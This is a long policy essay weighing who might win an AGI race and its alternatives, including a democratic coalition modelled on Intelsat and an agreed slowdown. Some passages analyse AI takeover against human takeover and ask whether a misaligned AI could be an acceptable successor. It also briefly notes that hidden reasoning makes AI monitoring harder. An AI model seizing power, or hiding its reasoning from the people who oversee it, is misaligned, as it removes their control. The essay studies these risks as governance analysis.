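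AI could also refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Such an AI would still be aligned in the sense used here, because its developers would intend the refusal. But many copies of one AI do not protect a country the way many people do. Twenty officials who each have a 10% chance of refusing will stop a plot 88% of the time, because only one of them has to refuse. Twenty copies of the same AI will probably all make the same decision, so the AI would need an 88% chance of refusing to give equal protection.

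Leaders could get around an AI's refusal by changing the law, declaring an emergency or retraining the AI. The AI would therefore need a rule against helping anyone seize power by any means, and no leader should be able to retrain it alone. An AI that overruled elected leaders whenever it disagreed with their reading of the law would also be dangerous. A narrower rule would let it refuse to help but forbid it to act against the government on its own initiative.

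The last safeguard is a time limit. Forethought proposes that a project start under interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a certain number of years, as happened with the satellite organisation Intelsat. People would probably design better permanent rules later, after more thought and with AI to help them. But by the deadline, the project may be stronger than anyone who could hold it to the agreement. Making the project's powers expire automatically would help. For example, its computers could stop running the most advanced models unless several bodies renewed their permission. A leader who wanted to stay in control would then have to persuade all of those bodies, instead of just delaying the negotiations.

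These rules are easiest to agree on early, while no party can be sure its own leader will be in office when the technology arrives.

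## How a democratic winner compares with other winners

A democracy with weak safeguards may still be a better winner than anyone else who could come first. This comparison leaves aside the chance that a race kills everyone. A democratic state, an authoritarian state, a small group that has seized power or a misaligned AI could win the race, or several powers could hold one another in check. The average value of the race futures that humanity survives, *s*, depends on how good and how likely each outcome is. It excludes an AI takeover, which may still have some value.

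### Would a pleasant dictatorship be enough?

China is the only authoritarian state whose companies are near the frontier of AI, so in practice an authoritarian winner means the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Someone who mainly cares about welfare can favour an American lead while conceding that average welfare under the CCP might be fairly high. Governments police speech partly because they fear losing power, so a government whose AI made rebellion impossible would have less reason to do so. AI might also make central planning work about as well as markets, or at least prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Historically, though, secure authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. People who value democracy or human rights for their own sake will also rate such a future lower.

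The main objection is that a pleasant future may still lack most of the value it could have had. In recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and much of this change began in societies where reformers could publish and organise. If the best futures depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, a few Chinese Communist Party leaders with an official ideology are unlikely to develop them. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is the system of government rather than Chinese culture.

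This argument can succeed even if a typical future would be better under the Party than under a democracy. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, a typical future under the Party is worth 0.05, and a typical democratic one is worth 0.04. If the democracy has a 10% chance of reaching a future worth 0.9 and the Party has a 2% chance, a democratic win is worth about 0.126 on average and a Party win about 0.067. If the democracy's chance were only 3%, the two would be about equal.

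It is uncertain how much more likely a good outcome is if a democracy wins than if another government does. Open societies also kept slaves, and the United States has vast factory farms today. Openness protects bad ideas as well as good ones, and some Western groups might use their freedom to settle in space and live by their own cruel rules.

### AI as a tool of repression

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects AI to make autocracy harsher. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI could also advise rulers on strategy, and personal AI agents could spend years shaping their users' opinions.

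Such agents weaken the hope that a secure dictator would allow free speech. A government that could change what people wanted to say would not need to silence them, but it would still end the debate that moral progress may require.

Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Better technology has so far brought more control there. This is only partial evidence of how a regime with nothing left to fear would behave, since the Chinese Communist Party has never been in that position.

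Amodei worries most about the CCP, then about democracies with advanced AI, followed by other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies like his own. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance of their own citizens and mass propaganda. His argument therefore supports a democratic winner much more strongly if that winner keeps to these limits.

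Some historical evidence suggests that the type of government matters. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that totalitarian regimes caused 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, other authoritarian regimes 30%, and democracies less than 3%. These figures cover intentional killing and leave out accidental famines. Its writers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. Democracies were also rare for much of the period, so they had fewer opportunities to do harm.

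Democracies have also supported killing by others. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a critic raised Cold War massacres by anti-communist regimes. A co-author replied that Western support for such regimes was a failure to live up to liberal principles, not a result of them. This may be a fair defence of liberalism, but a democratic winner could fail in the same way.

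### The view from other countries

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each government's AGI and why anyone considers it obvious that America's would be better.

According to some of the replies, America's free press, courts and non-profit organisations could expose or stop abuses, and its elections give the country several chances to change direction while AI is arriving. According to another reply, the CCP would share the wealth more fairly, because American workers' wages have stagnated while the very rich have grown richer. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tends to invest in industrial and military strength instead of helping consumers, according to a further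 reply.

The blog post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (June 2026), written by a citizen of an American ally, applies Anthropic's complaints about China to the United States. It accuses the White House of using AI to help breach international law, fight illegal wars and hack foreign governments, and cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide. The writer still slightly prefers an American victory, but thinks a Chinese one would not be much worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

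America's record gives foreigners reason to worry. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. China has cracked down on Hong Kong after promising the city self-government, and it sells surveillance technology to other autocratic governments. China has overthrown fewer distant governments than the United States, but it has had much less power to do so, and it might not stay restrained if it won the AI race.

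Foreigners benefit from American democracy, although less than Americans do. They can't vote, but they can publish in the United States, use its courts and try to persuade its citizens, which is much harder to do in China.

These comparisons all assume that a country's current system of government predicts how it would behave after winning. A commenter on the June 2026 post doubts this, because American presidents are ambitious too and could use AI to entrench themselves. If a failed democracy would be as good as CCP rule, a 50% chance of failure halves the democratic winner's advantage. If it would be worse, perhaps because one person held unchecked power, the advantage could disappear. In the example above, with a failed democracy worth 0.03, the democratic winner is better than the CCP only if its chance of staying democratic is above about 39%.

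### A survey on eternal punishment

In some of the worst possible futures, the winner makes people suffer on purpose. To find out how many people might want this, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It kept the answers of 1,084 after excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or gave inconsistent answers.

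One statement said that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others described a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. People counted as consistent supporters if they agreed with a statement, separately chose "forever" for how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

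In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of people consistently supported the statement about hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across questions about creating hell or a similar system, the figures were about 10–14% for the United States and 16–19% for China.

Careless answers probably don't explain all of this, since someone who clicked at random would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time. But the filtering removed almost two thirds of the participants and greatly changed some results. Before filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. After filtering, that threshold fell to 10%. The paper reports that its main results barely change without the attention checks, but it also warns about differences in translation, unrepresentative samples and the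 unreliability of answers to such abstract questions.

The difference of 5 or 6 percentage points between China and the United States could also be sampling error. If each of the six countries supplied about 180 of the 1,084 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence against a Chinese winner, especially since it did not measure what Chinese leaders want.

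The survey is stronger evidence against giving any one person absolute power. If the answers reflect real preferences, a ruler chosen at random from either country would have more than a one in ten chance of wanting eternal punishment. People who seize power may be worse than a random choice, since support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism. David Althaus, who co-wrote the report, thinks that differences in ultimate values will matter more once AI has ended scarcity, because people will have less reason to argue about jobs and prices.

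### Human takeover and AI takeover

AI that reliably obeys people is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to someone who wants to seize it, so it matters which kind of takeover would be worse. Davidson (2025), in a rough research note titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse.

He expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does, because developers reward AI for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch it much more closely than anyone watches a person. Evolution, by contrast, often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, who can still benefit from selfish behaviour that nobody notices.

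But the people and AIs that take over will not be average. An AI takeover would show that the developers' training had failed in some important way, and a human takeover would suggest that the human was unusually ruthless. Davidson draws two bell curves to show how much this could matter. To put numbers on them, suppose humans' values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, where higher is better, and AIs' values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2 because they are less predictable. Then 16% of each group score below −1. If only these take over, the AIs among them score −2.1 on average and the humans −1.5, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

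Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their restraint, meaning their respect for the law and for other people's control. Training might give an AI good goals but not restraint. The table shows the average score of those who take over if they are the 16% with the least restraint and restraint is only partly correlated with good values.

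| Correlation between restraint and good values | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |

On these assumptions, AI takeover is worse only if the correlation is above about 0.66. The correlation could be stronger for humans than for AIs, since people who seize power are often callous and manipulative. If it is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, humans who take over score −1.2 and AIs that take over score 0.1.

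Davidson adds that a human dictator is more likely to be sadistic or vengeful and to mishandle threats between powerful AI systems. But a dictator could take advice from AI, and might treat people better once there was nothing left to gain by hurting them.

He also gives a reason to doubt his conclusion. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward only success. An AI trained mainly this way might care about using resources efficiently and finishing on time, and fill the future with activity that is worthless to people.

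In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objects that AI systems often learn goals that their trainers never intended. For example, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The commenter also thinks that AI is much more likely than a human to cause extinction, because most human desires beyond physical needs, even the desire to be feared, involve other people.

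Another commenter replies that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. The commenter argues that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. The first commenter answers that survivors of such a regime could still hope for change, which extinction would rule out. That is a good reason to prefer a human dictator to extinction if the dictator's rule might end, but a weaker one if AI could make the regime permanent.

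For someone deciding whether to work on alignment, the relevant AI takeovers may be less bad than average. Their work matters most when alignment would otherwise narrowly fail, and an AI that is only slightly misaligned may keep many human values.

Davidson's argument also assumes that developers can monitor AI's thinking and shape its character. The 2026 findings about hidden reasoning and alignment training make both look harder.

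The harm from a human takeover also depends on what the person who takes over wants. In another discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a commenter distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power but don't want to make anyone suffer forever. A pure conqueror might listen to moral arguments or compromise with people who have other values. But the report itself finds that most fanatical leaders came to power through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. A takeover is therefore more likely than an election to put a fanatic in charge.

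### Could a misaligned AI make good use of the future?

Even a misaligned AI might do something worthwhile with the universe. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often dismiss this because they picture an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that many people instead feel we should be happy for our AI descendants.

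That second intuition comes from comparing AI to children. Comparing AI to a company is just as reasonable, and few people would be glad to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the galaxy pursuing something like profit. An AI might be conscious and deserve kind treatment, yet still do nothing valuable with the resources it controlled. Developers could also train an AI to seem sympathetic, so people's sympathy for it is poor evidence that it should be in charge.

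One way to make the question precise is to call an AI a *good successor* if giving it control would be better than a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This test is demanding because the future under that AI would have to be at least 90% as valuable as one with aligned AI.

A thought experiment suggests that some unaligned AI could be an acceptable winner. In it, people simulate evolution on a computer until it produces an intelligent civilisation, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would be alien and unaligned, but if they came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, it is hard to say why their flourishing should matter much less than ours. If every civilisation did this instead of accepting a 10% risk of extinction, they would in effect swap worlds and avoid the risk. A ruthless civilisation could cheat by accepting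 a new world without giving up its own, so the simulators would first have to test whether the simulated civilisation was generous, which might be as hard as alignment.

No company builds AI like this, so the thought experiment does not show that today's systems would be good successors. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that suffer. But AIs could also turn out to be more conscious than people, and most people don't try to create as much welfare as possible either. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a critic expects that people who reflect deeply will become more altruistic, but concedes that none of their arguments makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

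Another advantage of aligned AI is that people who keep control can choose to hand it over later, but they may never get it back if they lose it.

If misaligned AI might create some value, the race looks slightly better relative to a democratic government building aligned AI first. In the earlier example, a race with a 30% chance of ending badly was worth 0.07. If every bad ending is an AI takeover, and the AI achieves a quarter of the value of a future in which humanity survives, the race is worth 0.0775. A democratic outcome worth 0.075 would then be worth less than the race, whereas before it was worth more.

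### Several powers in balance

A race might not produce a single winner. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast in which users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a multipolar outcome at 74%. One reply to Tomás B. argues that people rarely choose between AGI in America and AGI in China, and more often affect whether China gets it a few months or a year after America does. Even much weaker states might survive for a long time, as North Korea has with the help of nuclear weapons.

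Dividing the future among several powers is not automatically better than letting one of them win. Suppose there are three equally strong powers, and value is proportional to resources. One power would make the future worth 0.2 if it controlled everything, and the other two would make it worth nothing. If each gets a third of the resources, the future is worth about 0.067. The expected value is the same if one power takes everything and each is equally likely to win. Dividing the future removes the risk of a bad winner taking everything, but it also removes the chance of a good one doing so.

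The difference arises because the powers could bargain with one another and learn from one another's experiments. If this raised the value of the divided future from 0.067 to 0.1, that future would be better than the lottery unless the chance of a war that destroyed everything was above about 33%.

A balance of power that includes fanatics is more likely to end in war. Fanatics tend to be overconfident and to see compromise as betrayal, and others believe their threats more readily than their promises. Democracies very rarely fight each other, so a balance among them would be much safer than one between democracies and hostile autocracies. Current Affairs warns that Amodei's earlier proposal for an "entente" of democracies could create two armed blocs like those before the First World War, when a local conflict drew in all the allies on both sides.

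Even if the powers were at peace, people could still live badly under some of them. Amodei fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several autocracies cannot conquer each other but each represses its own people. Other powers might leave repressive regimes alone because intervening would require too much sacrifice or because they respected sovereignty. A fanatical regime that permanently held even 1% of the universe could cause enormous suffering. Any power could also threaten to create suffering to extract concessions.

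Competition could also erode good values. Suppose two powers start out equal, and one grows by 6% a year by exploiting digital minds while the other treats them well and grows by 5%. After 100 years, the exploiter has about 72% of the combined economy, and after 500 years it has more than 99%. A firm division of territory or an enforceable ban on exploitation could prevent this. So could technology good enough to make up for the growth the other power loses by treating digital minds well.

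Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check as people do. A person's power is limited partly because they can be in only one place, must rely on others and eventually die. An AI can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow, and the copies may cooperate almost perfectly. A balance of power between states might therefore last only while people controlled each state's AI.

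### How the rankings compare

People's rankings of these outcomes depend on what worries them most. The table gives one plausible ranking for each concern, assuming that the democratic winner stays democratic and that the balance includes both democracies and autocracies.

| Main concern or belief | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Moral progress needs open debate | Democracy, balance of powers, authoritarian state, small group, misaligned AI |
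| No country should rule the others | Balance of powers, democracy, authoritarian state, small group, misaligned AI |
| Human usurpers are worse than AI ones | Democracy, balance of powers, authoritarian state, misaligned AI, small group |
| Deliberate cruelty is the greatest danger | Democracy, misaligned AI, balance of powers, authoritarian state, small group |

All four rankings put a lasting democracy above an authoritarian state, and an authoritarian state above a small group. They differ most on misaligned AI, which comes second in one and last in two others. Someone who expects the democracy to fail would have to rank it lower, perhaps as low as the small group.

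A balance of powers is the only outcome ever ranked above a lasting democracy, so the comparison with a race depends heavily on its value. Suppose that, if humanity survives a race, there is a 40% chance of a democratic winner worth 0.12, a 30% chance of an authoritarian state worth 0.05, a 10% chance of a small group worth 0.03 and a 20% chance of a balance of powers worth 0.1. A race that humanity survives is then worth 0.086 on average, well below the 0.12 of a guaranteed democratic winner. The race would have the higher average only if a balance of powers were worth more than 0.27.

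## Alternatives to both: a shared project or an agreed slowdown

A national project can be better than a race and still be a poor choice, because governments have other options. They could share a project with other governments, leave development to regulated companies, or agree with rivals to slow down or not to build superintelligence. Suppose a race is worth 0.07, as before, a national project is worth 0.08, and some third option is worth 0.10. A government that compared only the first two would choose the project and give up a fifth of the value it could have had.

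### A project run by a coalition of democracies

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that the United States and eight allies build AGI together. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The nine founders would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Any member that wanted to train a very large model (one using more than 10²⁷ operations) outside the project would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

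These rules would give the project a monopoly among its members for a while. It could then stop at the most dangerous point for a few months without another Western developer overtaking it, though China still might.

Forethought compares this plan with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Why the coalition might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Allies limit what one country can do with the AI; more legitimate; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secure |
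| Regulated companies | Less racing, so more time for safety; perhaps better security | More centralised |
| UN-led project | Easier to set up; authoritarian states gain less influence; less exposed to Security Council vetoes | Weaker claim to act for the whole world; China is more likely to stay out, and might then race or go to war |

Forethought tentatively prefers the coalition but has become more hesitant. It now thinks AI is more likely to speed up its own improvement only modestly, and companies are more likely to solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is some evidence that the speed-up won't be modest.

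The best argument for sharing the project is that it makes a dictatorship less likely. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* illustrates this with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is 20% if one leader is in charge, but 0.16% if a plot needs the leaders of four countries. This assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are unrelated, although authoritarian movements often spread between countries. It also assumes that a plot would need all four leaders, which depends on the project's rules.

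Under the draft treaty, members would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Other members could buy up to 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not secretly trained very large models or attacked members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and its allies could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what principles the AI must follow and when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. America's allies could therefore block a president who wanted to make the AI loyal to him.

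A president might also ignore the votes. To guard against this, Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computers outside the United States, splitting the encrypted models into parts that different founders hold, and giving every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. These safeguards probably matter more than the voting rules, because they would still work if the United States broke the treaty. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, but an American government that broke the treaty would then keep all the chips it owned.

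The switches also create a risk. If each of nine founders could shut the project down alone, and each had a 3% chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, there would be a 24% chance each year that at least one of them did.

In its note on world government, Forethought argues for voting shares that are both weighted and fixed. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens. Giving each country one vote would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed shares would become less fair as populations changed, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. The draft treaty would require a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

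Countries outside the project would get part of its profits, access to some of its models and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty or persecute people on their soil. These terms are meant to give outsiders less reason to steal the models, neglect safety or attack. The promise about sovereignty has the same commitment problem, since nobody could enforce it once the project was dominant. Sharing profits before then would be more convincing.

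Even the leading country would have reasons to share. Forethought points out that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance, with allies sharing the cost, supplying researchers and guaranteeing its supply of chips. The allies could also press it to share by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus when they feared an American monopoly in airliners. But the more the plan entrenches American dominance, the less it will reassure China.

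### The Intelsat precedent

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build a network alone. The US chose to share the project because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries.

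In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

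Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited region in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold at most 40% of the votes, and COMSAT gave up its role as manager. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. The end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

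Intelsat shows that a dominant country can share an important technology and later give up control on schedule. But the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it traded influence it would probably lose anyway for a quick start on good terms. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to keep such a bargain. Satellites also couldn't help anyone overthrow a government, and armed forces built their own networks.

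The timing is also discouraging. Two years from the founding law to a signed agreement is fast for a treaty, but the United States leads China by only about seven months. America's allies now have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, because the chip industry depends on them, and they might hold out for better terms. Negotiators would therefore have to start well before anyone was close to AGI.

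### Democracies only, or everyone?

Because AGI will shape everyone's future, every country could take part as an equal in a project to build it. Forethought gives three arguments against this. First, the United States would have to give up so much power that it would probably build AGI alone instead. Second, most of those affected would have no vote either way, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. Third, most of the gain in the variety of moral views represented comes from moving from dictatorship to democracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, but going from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

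Counting people this way understates what the wider project would add. Nine rich allies share many assumptions about religion, family and property, and the next seven billion people would bring moral views that are rare among the first billion.

Forethought also argues that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

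The original survey, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with country figures ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. This median matches Forethought's figure for the likely members. The 64% is probably a population-weighted average instead, in which India alone would count for about two fifths. Weighting by population makes sense if a world government would have one vote per person. If it had one vote per country, the median would be a better guide, and it gives no sign that the typical surveyed country is more authoritarian than the likely members.

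American opinion matters most for the coalition, since the United States would have most of the votes. Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism* gives a figure of 32% for the United States, and VOA reports that Americans were more favourable to both a strong leader and military rule than people in half the other countries. These answers may be weak evidence of what people would do. When Pew asked how to improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it. The survey also left out China, which would have about a sixth of the votes in a global democracy.

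People may be less hostile to a world government than politicians assume. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected the idea only when the question didn't specify the kind of government and the analysis gave each country equal weight. This weakens the claim that the public would never accept a wider project, though it doesn't make the American government more willing to give up power.

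Those left out could object that nine countries with about 9% of the world's people would decide for everyone. India would get a stake of about 0.9% from the 10% set aside for countries in good standing. If that stake carried votes and India bought no more, each American would have about 240 times the voting power of each Indian. Forethought rejects one vote per country partly because it would create inequalities about as large in the other direction. It concedes that its plan underrepresents most of humanity, but thinks the plan may be the best arrangement the United States would accept.

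That argument about American power may be true, but it doesn't address fairness. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect poorer countries with weak institutions to suffer disproportionately from AI that others build. Under the draft treaty, those countries could lose access to AI trade if they train a large model without permission, even though they had almost no part in writing the rules.

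### Agreeing not to build it

Governments could also agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now. Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend a deal in which the United States and China would delay it until 2040. Katzke and Futerman favour a treaty covering only the most advanced general-purpose projects. Military drones, hacking tools and AI that could design bioweapons would need separate agreements, because a treaty that covered all AI would be impossible to check.

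Their reasoning draws on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. This is easiest when they can distinguish the banned activity from civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the country's army and economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable chips, and no economy can depend on a technology nobody has built yet. Countries could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors would learn little else.

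Satellites can already detect large data centres without anyone's permission. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could help establish what the data centres were doing. Each method would miss some violations, but Katzke and Futerman think the methods together would be reliable enough, since countries that fear a race need only limited trust to hold back. They say that in the nuclear age, too, a lack of political will was a greater obstacle than technology.

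The argument's weakest assumption is that inspectors can recognise a superintelligence project. Companies already sell general-purpose models that help build their successors, so ordinary commercial research may lead to superintelligence. A data centre that serves customers during the day could train a forbidden model at night, and satellite images would not show the difference.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds every year. After four years, a model trained just below the legal limit would be as capable as one that would have needed 81 times that limit when the treaty began. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually inspect universities and small companies.

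Faster research also leaves less time to catch cheating. If inspectors have a 50% chance each year of discovering a secret project, they have an 88% chance of catching one that takes three years. If AI shortens the project to six months, that chance falls to 29%.

Whether that is enough depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10, getting caught leads to a race worth 1, and succeeding in secret is worth 20. A country would then gain on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught was above 53%, so the agreement would deter the slow project but not the fast one. Katzke and Futerman would reply that succeeding alone is worth far less than 20, because the cheating country would probably lose control of its AI or its own government. Leaders who believed this wouldn't cheat even if nobody was watching. A treaty is therefore safest when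 both governments fear the technology itself, but no inspection system can guarantee that their successors will fear it too.

Somebody would also have to act when inspectors found a violation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of such a conflict may by itself deter violations. But that fear might not stop a government that was weeks from building transformative AI, and its rivals might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over ambiguous evidence. A treaty could instead impose smaller penalties earlier, such as cutting off chip supplies when a country refuses an inspection.

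A slowdown also gives people time, but the benefit depends on how they use it. If they work on alignment and improve institutions, the future could be much better. Otherwise the same race starts later, perhaps with more countries in it.

### Prospects at the end of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan of Anthropic's co-founder, Dario Amodei. Under it, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown, and he still wants to restrict its access to chips.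 Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing and promising similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that Amodei was right.

Within a week, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object only to competitors slowing down together, not to a company doing so by itself. But senior employees of several companies had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The companies may therefore be free to slow down alone, which they feel unable to do, but slowing down together, which they prefer, could be illegal. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow exemption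 for safety discussions. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for one before beginning.

Chinese officials and state media were suspicious. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily, which called the companies' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but argues that it shouldn't become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

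China is developing its own rules, which according to CNA rely on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, so a treaty that depended on them would require more of China than its own rules do. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that an official Chinese safety framework warned in September of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control. But Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel the risks that American companies were describing.

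In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Chinese companies are also talking openly about AI that improves itself, and one, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

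A few days after the essay appeared, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. Before the meeting, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, expressed hope for a binding agreement with containment rules for self-improving models, joint early warnings and outside audits before release. The two leaders have announced no such agreement, but both sides now describe loss of control as a real danger, and a treaty would have to start from that shared concern.

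### The options on one scale

The earlier method for valuing an attempt also works for these options. The numbers below are invented, except for the race's value of 0.07, which comes from the earlier example.

| Option | Chance that it works | Risk of catastrophe if it works | Value of a surviving future if it works | Value if it fails | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | 40% | 15% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
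| Democratic coalition | 25% | 15% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.077 |
| Regulated companies | 50% | 25% | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| UN-led project | 3% | 15% | 0.16 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Agreed slowdown | 15% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.076 |

The national project is easier to set up than the coalition because only one government has to agree. The coalition leads to a better future if it works, because a dictatorship is less likely, and does less damage if it fails, because outsiders have less to fear. On these numbers, the coalition is better than the national project if the coalition's chance of working is above 16%. The national project would be as good as the coalition if its own chance of working rose from 40% to about 52%.

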